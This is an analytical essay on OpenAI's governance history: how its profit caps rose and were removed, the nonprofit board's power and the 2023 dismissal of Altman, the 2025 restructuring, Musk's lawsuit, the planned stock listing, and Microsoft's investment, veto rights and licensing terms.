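When Klein mentioned the cap of 100 times in 2021, Altman replied that it had come down with every round and was in "single digits now". The agreements are consistent with this, with multiples of 100, then 20, then 6. But the dollar amount OpenAI might owe its investors before the nonprofit got anything kept growing, because each new investment added another capped claim.

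Under the January 2023 agreement, Microsoft's $60 billion limit would also increase by 20% a year, starting in January 2025. After ten increases the limit would be about $370 billion, and the cap would have risen from 6 times the investment to 37 times. After sixteen it would pass 100 times. Some press reports applied the rise to OpenAI's caps in general, but the ruling records it only for this one investment. In 2019 some people had worried that OpenAI would one day raise the cap.

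There is a reasonable case for letting a cap rise. A fixed cap is worth less the longer an investor waits to reach it, which encourages investors to want profits quickly, while a safety-minded laboratory should want patient investors. But 20% a year is about twice the long-run return on American shares, which seems like a lot to pay investors for waiting. If OpenAI took decades to become hugely profitable, the cap could grow so large that it rarely reduced what Microsoft received.

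OpenAI (2023) wrote in its announcement of the deal that it "remains a capped-profit company", which was literally true. The label was also useful to Microsoft. Semafor reported that Microsoft told regulators it owned no part of OpenAI and only had a right to capped profits.

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with ordinary stock. He wrote that the old structure had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. He implied that competition would limit any one company's profits, so the caps would matter less.

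If so, investors should not have minded keeping the caps, since a cap that nobody expects to reach costs them nothing. But complexity may have been a nuisance, and investors also disliked the nonprofit's control, so their wish for a new structure doesn't prove that they expected to hit their caps. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could go ahead only if OpenAI completed its conversion by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025, and the caps on Microsoft's returns disappeared entirely, GeekWire reports.

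### What the nonprofit's claim was worth

Removing a cap takes money from whoever would have received the excess. In the example, if the company ends up worth $500 billion, removing the cap moves $4 billion from the nonprofit to the investor.

The nonprofit loses something even if the company is currently worth less than the threshold. Its claim resembles a call option, a contract that pays out only if a price rises above a set level. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of ending up worth $50 billion and a 10% chance of ending up worth $2 trillion. The cap will probably never take effect, in which case the nonprofit will get nothing from the 1% stake. But the stake is worth $2.45 billion on average, of which the investor can expect $0.55 billion and the nonprofit $1.9 billion, more than three-quarters of the total.

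A fair price for the nonprofit's claim therefore depends almost entirely on how likely an extreme success is. This put OpenAI in an awkward position, because it had justified the high cap in 2019 by predicting such a success. If OpenAI had meant that prediction and still believed it, the nonprofit's claim was the most valuable thing in the company. If it now expected ordinary profits, both the claim and the original promise to humanity were worth much less.

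During the 2024 negotiations, people were discussing giving the nonprofit $37.5 billion in equity, about a quarter of the company's valuation at the time. Wiblin had heard that $80 billion might be fairer. He and Chan Loui were troubled that the investment banks worked for OpenAI and Microsoft, while the nonprofit had published no valuation of its own. Chan Loui noted that the nonprofit had not yet received any distributions from the business.

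Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI as a whole at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low estimate presumably suited Microsoft, because a claim with a fixed ceiling makes up a larger share of a smaller company. The two sides settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which the SoftBank round diluted to 27%.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. At the implied valuation of $500 billion, its shares were worth about $130 billion, far more than the figures discussed a year earlier. OpenAI also gave it a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

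Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table compares the 26% stake with the old claim, assuming a total cap of $250 billion and ignoring the warrant and any future dilution.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit under the old cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
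| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two columns are equal at about $340 billion. The nonprofit does better with shares below that value and worse above it. The true break-even point is probably higher, since Microsoft's cap was rising and newer investors had their own claims. If the total cap had reached $500 billion, the nonprofit would have done better with shares up to about $680 billion. But no plausible adjustment changes the bottom row much. The nonprofit gave up most of the fortune that AGI might have brought it in exchange for a large and much more certain sum.

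Microsoft's gain is clearer. Its 27% stake, which has no cap, was worth about $135 billion at the conversion. Under the old caps, after one annual increase, Microsoft could have received at most $104 billion, leaving aside the $750 million it had added in late 2024.

Wiblin warned that if the nonprofit was paid in shares, it might be unable to sell them for years, and by then it might be too late for grants to influence the development of AGI. He also doubted that money could replace what the nonprofit was giving up, because foundations struggle to spend even a few billion dollars a year usefully on AI safety. Chan Loui agreed that a position inside a leading AI company was "not a numerical amount". At the time, they expected the nonprofit to give up control along with its excess profits. The two state attorneys general later insisted that it keep some control, though people dispute how much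 power that leaves its board.

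## The nonprofit board's power over the company

The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely rich. In the meantime, the nonprofit's board had the final say on matters such as when to release a model and whether to keep the chief executive. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 tested how strong that power was in practice.

### The rules of 2019

OpenAI LP had to put the Charter ahead of its investors' returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision about paying investors or employees.

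The paperwork for investors and employees opened with a big purple box containing a warning about the Charter. A later agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that investors would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation.

On 11 March 2019 the board had eight members:

- Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (who chaired the board) and Sutskever.
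- Five did not: Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's company Neuralink).

The outsiders had a majority, but some had ties that a rule about personal finances might not cover. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and Karnofsky was Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. OpenAI also didn't say who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict of interest.

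Even so, investors had much less power than usual. In an ordinary start-up, Weiss explains, each investor who leads a large funding round normally gets a board seat, and investors often hold a majority by the later stages. They usually get vetoes over major decisions long before that. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws reportedly let the board choose its own members and set its own size, though it is unclear how long those provisions stayed in force.

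The duty to the Charter, the most striking legal feature of the 2019 structure, was supposed to protect directors from investors who might sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. Weiss thinks they hardly needed the protection. Directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Silicon Valley investors also seldom sue the companies they fund, because suing would hurt the investors' own reputations.

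### Karnofsky's objection

At least one director, Karnofsky, did not vote for the new company. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he objected during the conversion because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit, saying, "I can't do that in good faith." The blogger Zvi quotes their report in *OpenAI #16*.

Notes from the time reportedly show that Karnofsky voted against the plan. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might prompt someone to investigate whether the new structure was legitimate, and the minutes recorded an abstention instead, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the New Yorker that several employees remembered Karnofsky abstaining, and it supplied the minutes.

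The minutes cannot settle the dispute, since the allegation is that they are wrong. The employees' memories are some evidence, but the vote had taken place seven years earlier. Notes from the time would normally be better evidence, though their reliability depends a lot on who took them.

As far as the reporting shows, Karnofsky complained about the price, not about who would control the company. In 2019 the nonprofit gave up part of its future profits but kept its authority. The question of whether it got a fair price came up again in 2024, when the sums were much larger.

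### Why one commenter trusted the board

Some people who worried about AI risk thought the nonprofit's control was good enough. In an August 2020 discussion on LessWrong, one participant thought the new company looked like a way to make money from OpenAI's recent advances, and did not find its assurances about safety very encouraging.

A commenter disagreed and found the change "moderately encouraging", because OpenAI had now managed two reorganisations that gave it access to more resources and seemed unlikely to compromise safety very much. The commenter argued that if building AGI depended on assembling a coalition with enormous resources, rather than on a sudden insight by someone with few resources, then being good at such transitions was part of keeping AGI safe.

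The first participant asked why adding a profit motive wouldn't be dangerous. The commenter agreed that it would be by default, but considered OpenAI's safeguards "basically adequate". They had spent an hour looking for improvements to the structure and found none. They ranked the cap fairly low among the safeguards, and ranked highest the nonprofit board's control over decisions, together with the implied fact that investors did not choose its members.

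They gave other reasons too:

- OpenAI might otherwise have become an ordinary for-profit company, and they thought the partnership had made this much less likely.
- Profit is most corrupting when other people bear the harm, as with cigarettes. A company that destroys the world destroys itself as well, so the commenter worried more about psychological pressure to believe that a system was safe.
- A company that wants money soon might build narrow commercial tools instead of AGI. They considered this a weak argument.

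The other participant accepted the comparison with cigarettes but said there might be no clear alarm. Economic incentives could push a laboratory slightly further each time while everything still looked fine. This seems like the better argument. A company can take on too much risk without wanting a catastrophe, and it can more easily believe its system is safe when a lot of money depends on it.

The commenter was probably right to rank the board above the cap, which later began to rise. They also considered who would choose the directors, which many people overlooked. But they didn't discuss what would happen if the staff and the main investor refused to accept a decision by the directors.

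### Formal and informal control

Weiss's main criticism of OpenAI's structure concerns the gap between formal and informal control. Formal control consists of legal powers, such as votes, board seats and the right to dismiss an executive. Informal control comes from having something the company can't do without, such as money, computing power, rare skills or a founder whom investors trust.

Venture capitalists have long relied on informal control. They fund a start-up in instalments, and as it runs out of cash, its managers have more reason to do what the investors want. The start-up can look for money elsewhere, but if its existing investors refuse to put in more, other investors will wonder why.

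OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. It also depended on researchers whom any competitor would have liked to hire and who had owned equity in the company since 2019. The board could dismiss Altman or any of these researchers, but it could not stop the others from leaving.

Weiss uses a numerical example to show how even a well-meaning board might give in. Suppose a start-up has a product whose net value to society is V. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product less profitable. The only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product at once. If the company closes, the value is zero.

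Without the threat, the board would add the feature and release the product if the total came out positive. With the threat, it can only release the product as it is or close. So:

loss caused by the threat = the larger of (V + 10) and 0, minus the larger of V and 0

| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What the board does under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | closes the company | 0 |
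| −5 | 5 | closes the company | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | releases without the feature | 10 |

The board gives in only when the product does more good than harm even without the feature, which is also where society loses most. The board has behaved sensibly in every row. It could make itself immune to threats by refusing all risk, whatever the benefits, but it would also block many useful products.

The example assumes that the investor doesn't mind losing its investment. Most investors do, and a board that knows this can defy the threat. The threat is much more credible if the investor has an alternative.

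Weiss also doubts that outside directors are always better judges of safety. They may have fewer conflicts of interest than the founders, but they usually know less about the technology. OpenAI's outside directors also depended on management for information. Farrow and Marantz write that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing the board. McCauley heard about it from an employee who pulled her aside as she left the meeting.

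The board also learned late about an agreement among three of its members. When Altman became chief executive, he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed this to the New Yorker, though Brockman called the pact informal and said Altman had insisted on it for altruistic reasons. The other directors were alarmed to find that Altman had, in effect, given two colleagues the whole board's power to remove him.

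### November 2023

By November 2023 Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Zilis had left, and the board had six members. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined since 2019, voted to dismiss Altman. Their four votes were enough on a board of six but would not have been a majority on the 2019 board.

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November. Legally, the structure worked as OpenAI had described it in 2019. The directors removed the most powerful person in the company without asking its investors, who had no vote to stop them.

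Microsoft then announced that Altman would join it to lead a new AI team. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him, and investors considered writing down their holdings to zero. Many of the employees had money at stake. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares to outside investors, who valued the company at up to $90 billion. If the company had collapsed, the sale would probably not have happened.

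After five days the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Musk later alleged in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that Altman had picked new directors and that Microsoft had approved them, though as the plaintiff he had a strong incentive to describe events that way.

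The directors were in a worse position than the board in Weiss's example, which could at least stop a dangerous product by closing the company. If OpenAI's directors had held firm, most of the staff might have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no charity would have had a say over it. Microsoft could afford to make the offer because, although it risked losing much of its investment in OpenAI, it stood to gain the people who had made that investment valuable.

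It is harder to say how much the equity mattered. OpenAI had introduced it in 2019 partly to keep its researchers. By 2023 hardly anyone still worked for the charity, and the equity gave nearly all employees a financial reason to want Altman back. But they may also have liked Altman, believed that the company would do more good with him, or wanted to keep working together. Staff at a pure nonprofit could have threatened to leave for the same reasons, though they would have had less to lose by staying.

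The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* also says Altman returned because of Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments. The events are better evidence that the board depended on Microsoft and the workforce than that it had drifted from those commitments, since four of its six members did try to act on their own judgement.

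### Whether the board simply did it badly

A rival explanation is that the directors had enough power but wasted it. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but did not give examples. According to Platformer, an executive told employees the day after the dismissal that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication". Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in to run the company, then said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

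Platformer wrote that these statements all but exonerated Altman. They also made the letter easier to sign. The board was asking employees to accept the loss of a leader they admired, and perhaps of a large payout, for reasons it would not explain.

The board did have evidence. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages that he thought showed why Altman and Brockman should not run the company. He was so worried about Altman finding out that he sent them to other directors as disappearing messages. But according to Farrow and Marantz, none of the material was conclusive on its own. It described many small alleged deceptions, each of which might be dismissed. Such a case is hard to make in a short public statement, but a board planning to fire a famous chief executive needed a way to make it.

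Poor preparation probably explains much of why the board lost so completely and so fast. The board could have written up its evidence, found a successor the staff trusted, and promised that the share sale would go ahead. It might then have kept enough employees to make Microsoft's offer much less threatening.

But it doesn't replace Weiss's explanation. In an ordinary start-up, investors choose many of the directors and will often back them against a chief executive. OpenAI's rules had kept its directors independent of investors, so the investors had no particular loyalty to them, and employees had a financial interest in siding with Altman. Without such allies, the directors needed a stronger public case than most boards do, but the case they presented was weaker than most.

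The dispute over what Altman had done was never fully resolved in public. Taylor and Summers were supposed to oversee an investigation after his return, but OpenAI did not release a report on it. Altman said the directors who joined later had all received oral briefings. A person whom the New Yorker described as having direct knowledge of the situation called this claim a lie.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

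The new board had the same legal powers as the old one, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give them up by turning the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would get shares in it instead of control. Investors had put $6.6 billion into OpenAI that autumn on condition that it change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years.

The charity was in a weak position to bargain. Its directors worked part-time, and it had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022. It nominally controlled a company that investors valued at $157 billion.

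In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI had adopted its safeguards in 2019 to ensure that its charitable mission would still come first once it had investors, and so could not discard those safeguards while it kept the investors.

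Weiss thinks the letter's signatories relied too much on formal control, because giving investors and founders legal power may not change much if they already have most of the practical power. The events of November 2023 support his view, but the outcome of the letter's campaign only partly does. Attorneys general supervise charities but have no comparable authority over an ordinary company's purpose. Because a charity formally controlled OpenAI, two state officials could object to the plan even though the charity's own board had accepted it.

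OpenAI retreated on 5 May 2025. It would still create a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. Musk was also suing to stop the conversion, so the effects of the letter, the lawsuit and the two states' involvement are difficult to separate. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer discussed the campaign in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, in a section headed "Scrappy resistance probably worked".

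Some critics considered the retreat mostly cosmetic. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* pointed out that under the May plan the nonprofit could still dismiss the company's directors but would no longer manage the company day to day. The company's legal duty might also change from putting the mission first to balancing it against profit.

### The terms of October 2025

In the final terms, OpenAI partly addressed this criticism by making concessions about safety and control. Both attorneys general then agreed not to oppose the conversion.

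| | 2019 structure | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | The nonprofit's board, through the general partner | A separate company board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
| What they must put first | The Charter | On safety and security, the mission. On everything else, they balance shareholders' interests, the public benefit and the interests of others whom the company affects |
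| Who can stop a model's release | The nonprofit's board, as part of its general control | A safety and security committee of the nonprofit |

In one sense the nonprofit has lost power. Under the old structure, its board could intervene in anything, and investors always came second. Now the company's directors may weigh profit against the mission when they decide what to sell or how fast to expand. The special rule for safety and security applies only if someone decides that a question is about safety, much as the 2019 voting rule applied only if someone recognised a conflict. Spending another hundred billion dollars on data centres could count as ordinary business, although it might affect safety more than any single release.

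However, the committee's power to delay a model may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because a delay is far less drastic and gives employees less reason to walk out. A board that hesitates to repeat the dismissal of November 2023 might still be willing to hold back a product for three months. 80,000 Hours says the committee has "teeth" but asks whether it will use them.

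Another problem is that the two boards overlap. In April 2026, according to Farrow and Marantz, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. If those directors concluded that the company's board had failed, they would have to dismiss themselves. They must also consider shareholders' interests when they meet as the company's board but disregard them when they meet as the nonprofit's. The attorneys general required more separation between the boards, which would help if the new members were willing to disagree with the company.

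Investors had wanted a simpler structure, but they accepted one in which the nonprofit still appointed the directors. Perhaps they cared more about the caps than about control, or had concluded from the events of November 2023 that the nonprofit's control would rarely cause them problems.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. A federal jury heard the case in spring 2026. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the amount at stake at $150 billion.

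Musk lost in May because the jury found that he had missed the deadline for bringing his claims. In *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, O'Brien (2026) described the result as clearing an obstacle to selling shares to the public. Musk's loss also left the two attorneys general as the main outsiders who can hold the board to its duties. Weiss cites scholars who find that attorneys general often supervise charities weakly because they have few staff and many charities to watch.

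### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI told the US securities regulator in a confidential filing that it might sell shares to the public. It announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. The conversion had made a public sale much easier, because public investors generally expect to buy shares in a corporation. Weiss notes that a limited liability company, which OpenAI's business was before the conversion, would probably have to become a corporation before listing.

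OpenAI has since delayed its listing. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected.

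For now, the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and the company still needs very large amounts of outside funding. If the 2025 terms survive a listing, public shareholders will be able to sell their shares but not vote the directors out, and employees who own shares will see the effect of any sell-off on their savings the same day. The consequences of dismissing Altman in 2023 took a weekend to become clear, but the board of a listed company might face the consequences of a similar decision within minutes.

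## What Microsoft got for its billion dollars

Microsoft had no director on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Altman. Its influence came from a series of contracts, the first dating from July 2019. The two companies published only an outline of that contract's terms. In a joint press release (Microsoft, 2019), they said that they would build AI supercomputers together, that OpenAI would move its services to Azure (Microsoft's cloud business), and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising new technology. Documents and testimony from Musk's lawsuit have since revealed much of the rest, although Musk's side selected many of the documents.

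### The money and the cloud contract

Two days after the announcement, Kahn pointed out that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft, because OpenAI would be spending it on Azure. It is unclear how much did. If, for example, OpenAI spent $800 million of it on cloud computing that cost Microsoft $600 million to supply, Microsoft would have made $200 million on the sale, reducing the net cost of its stake to $800 million. If Microsoft sold the computing at or below cost, it would have saved nothing. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft's earlier dealings with OpenAI had been a loss leader, in which Microsoft provided cheap computing in exchange for publicity.

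By June 2026 Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI. In the preceding twelve months it received $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to a securities filing described by Lu (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. But according to GeekWire, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026.

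In July 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, which meant it could no longer switch suppliers or threaten to. It had left Amazon for Microsoft in 2016, when Altman negotiated $50 million of computing over three years. It then took its Dota 2 project to Google after Microsoft decided that the price OpenAI wanted was far too low. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to emails published by GeekWire.

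Microsoft wanted a customer that would strain Azure enough for its engineers to learn what to build. Within six months the companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. According to TechTalks, in May 2020 Microsoft described a machine built exclusively for OpenAI as one of the five most powerful in the world. OpenAI now had the use of the big computer its founders had wanted since 2017, although Microsoft owned it.

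### The stake, the board seat and the veto

Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company. He added that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it.

Microsoft had more power than this suggests. The investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to a June 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the court documents. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. A majority of the limited partners had to approve each one, with votes weighted by how much money they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions by itself. Brockman's statement may still have been accurate, because employees held equity without having put in capital, and a partner's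 share of the votes could be much larger than its share of the company.

The unused board seat was probably worth less than the veto, because it would have given Microsoft one vote among about nine. The 2019 rules also barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, so a Microsoft executive might have had to sit out the votes Microsoft cared about.

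Whether these rights gave Microsoft control of OpenAI was a central dispute at the trial. Nadella maintained that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that the approval rights were control in practice. Wetter said that Microsoft had never turned down a request for approval, but this is weak evidence against control, because OpenAI had little reason to propose something it expected Microsoft to refuse. Still, the approval rights only let Microsoft block decisions. Microsoft could not use them to order the release of a model or keep Altman in his job. The verdict did not address the question of control, because it concerned only Musk's missed deadline.

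### What OpenAI could refuse to license

OpenAI said in July 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for AGI research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Kahn asked how this fitted with OpenAI's founding aim of keeping AI out of corporate hands. Brockman saw no contradiction, saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any licence contrary to its mission.

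If Brockman described the contract correctly, each licence would be a separate decision, which was a real safeguard. But it's harder to refuse a partner when it supplies all your computers and you need its next investment. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

Microsoft's access also grew over three investments, through which it acquired OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to develop products from its technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products. Piedmont Exedra also reports that Microsoft could place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI, and would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. Even if OpenAI declines to hand over its next model, as it can, Microsoft will keep what those employees have learned.

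After Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, Nadella told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft would have "all the IP rights and all the capability". The remark suggests that OpenAI's freedom to refuse had become much less important, but it doesn't prove that Brockman was wrong about the first agreement, because the companies had signed two more by then. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella was questioned about the remark at the trial.

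### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The exclusion of AGI from the licence addressed the money Microsoft could earn by putting OpenAI's technology into its own products, which the profit cap did not cover. If the licence had covered AGI, Microsoft could have collected its capped return and then earned unlimited profits from the same system. Under the exclusion, the nonprofit's board would decide who could use AGI and on what terms.

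What Microsoft got therefore depends on what counts as AGI. The Charter defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In the July 2019 announcement, OpenAI instead described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and do so in more fields than any one person. A system with superb knowledge of physics, medicine and law might meet the second description years before it could do most jobs.

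Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived and so cut Microsoft off from future models, according to GeekWire. Microsoft would always want that declaration to come later. For OpenAI, an early declaration would end its obligations under the licence but might also drive away a partner it depended on. A board without a financial stake was perhaps the best available judge, but its decision would still have led to a dispute over an enormous sum.

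OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to define AGI by a profit figure in their 2023 agreement. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) recounts a report by The Information that AGI would exist under the agreement only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI's documents put that maximum at about $100 billion.

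This test has some merit, since a court can handle a sum of money more easily than a phrase like "most economically valuable work". But it would let Microsoft keep its access at least until OpenAI could afford to pay those investors in full, which was a strange result for a clause meant to put the mission first. The test also had little to do with danger. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon would not count as AGI if few people would pay for it, while an ordinary office assistant might if it were very popular.

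AI-risk critics worry about any system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and such a system might arrive before AGI. Even a perfect definition of AGI would therefore have left a gap, because the exclusion didn't restrict Microsoft's rights to anything less advanced. For systems short of AGI, the protection was Brockman's option to refuse.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

Dario Amodei had argued for putting the assist clause in the Charter, and keeping it was his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. As the deal was closing, he discovered that Microsoft had gained the power to veto a merger under the clause. Tech Brew reported this in a summary of a New Yorker investigation that drew on Amodei's private notes. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, so his account needs some corroboration.

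The June 2019 memo lists mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval. It is unclear whether anyone hid the provision from Amodei or meant it to defeat the Charter's assist clause. Large investors usually ask for a veto over mergers, and Microsoft's lawyers may have asked for this one without reading the Charter closely.

Microsoft's veto over mergers weakened the Charter's literal promise less than the stronger one OpenAI made in March 2019. The Charter says only that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and assist it. OpenAI could have done this without merging, by halting its own training runs and lending the other project its researchers. But in March OpenAI had also said it was willing to merge, even if its investors got little or nothing. By July a merger needed the consent of Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose. OpenAI might have argued that Microsoft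 couldn't use its vote to block such a merger, because every investor had agreed that the Charter came first, but nobody has had to test that argument.

The response from Altman that Tech Brew quotes is very general and doesn't answer the complaint about the veto. He said that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

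The journalist Karen Hao describes a second worry in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Some staff concerned with safety found that Altman had promised Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than they had understood from him. They feared these promises would make it much harder to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe.

This seems the more serious of the two complaints. The assist clause might never apply, but OpenAI has to decide whether to release each model it trains. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no commercial partner waiting for it. After July, withholding a model could mean disappointing the company that had paid for the computers. Brockman's account and the staff's fear are compatible, since OpenAI could have kept a legal right to refuse and still found it too hard to use.

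The Microsoft deal also contributed to the departures that produced Anthropic, though it is hard to say how much. Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) reports that Altman's lack of transparency about the deal helped convince Amodei that Altman's behaviour was dangerous, as did what Hao calls an apparent compulsion to tell people whatever would win their agreement. The underlying disagreement was over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. This is Hao's account of Amodei's reasons rather than Amodei's own, but a line Tech Brew quotes from Amodei's notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," is consistent with it.

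The quarrel seems to have been more about trust than about corporate money. Amodei stayed for well over a year after the deal, and Anthropic has since accepted billions from Amazon and an investment from Microsoft. Hao describes Amodei as wanting to speed up the development of AI while slowing its adoption. Someone with that view could welcome Microsoft's supercomputers and still object strongly to having to give Microsoft the models.

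### Goertzel's argument and the first products

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, argued in July 2019 that Microsoft could capture OpenAI through many small choices of project, without ever telling it to abandon its mission. Whenever two projects looked about equally promising, OpenAI would pick the one that Microsoft could use, and after enough of these choices it would mostly be doing Microsoft's research. Goertzel headed a competing project to build decentralised AI, and he had long doubted that advanced AI was likely to end in catastrophe. His argument may still be right, but it is poor evidence of what AI-risk critics were thinking.

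Any influence Microsoft's money had on OpenAI is hard to test for, because each small choice will have a respectable reason of its own. The best starting point is what OpenAI said about its work before the investment. In March 2019 it said it was not working on commercial products and hoped to work out how to produce a return "only once we've created safe AGI", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*.

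Fifteen months later, OpenAI launched its first product, a paid interface (API), as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. Early users included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet. OpenAI said it saw commercial products as one way to make sure it had enough funding.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusively" and stressed that developers would keep their access through the API, for which it had received tens of thousands of applications. Presumably Microsoft's exclusive right was to use the model itself, while other customers could only send it text and get text back.

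Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At a meeting that October, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI. Musk later testified that the licence ended his trust in Altman, according to Courthouse News.

OpenAI had clearly changed course, though its March 2019 statement began with the word "today" and was never a promise. The case for Goertzel's explanation is weaker. The API sold access to the same general-purpose models that OpenAI's researchers were already building, so it did not require them to drop AGI for something narrower. Nadella also testified that he and Scott had backed OpenAI because they thought its work on language models was the most promising approach. If so, OpenAI had already chosen that work before Microsoft invested.

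Hao also writes that several of the techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including research on how models improve with size and the method of training them on people's ratings of their answers. The people most worried about AI came to feel that the company had taken over their work and turned it against their values. The researchers had chosen these projects for their own reasons, but commercial pressure affected what OpenAI did with the results.

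Better evidence for Goertzel's view came later. In early 2018 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suggested to Brockman that they collaborate on AI that extended human abilities instead of beating humans, but he sensed little interest. In February 2021, while negotiating the next investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 the goal that people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes taken at the time by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify an investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales effort and its business for corporate customers.

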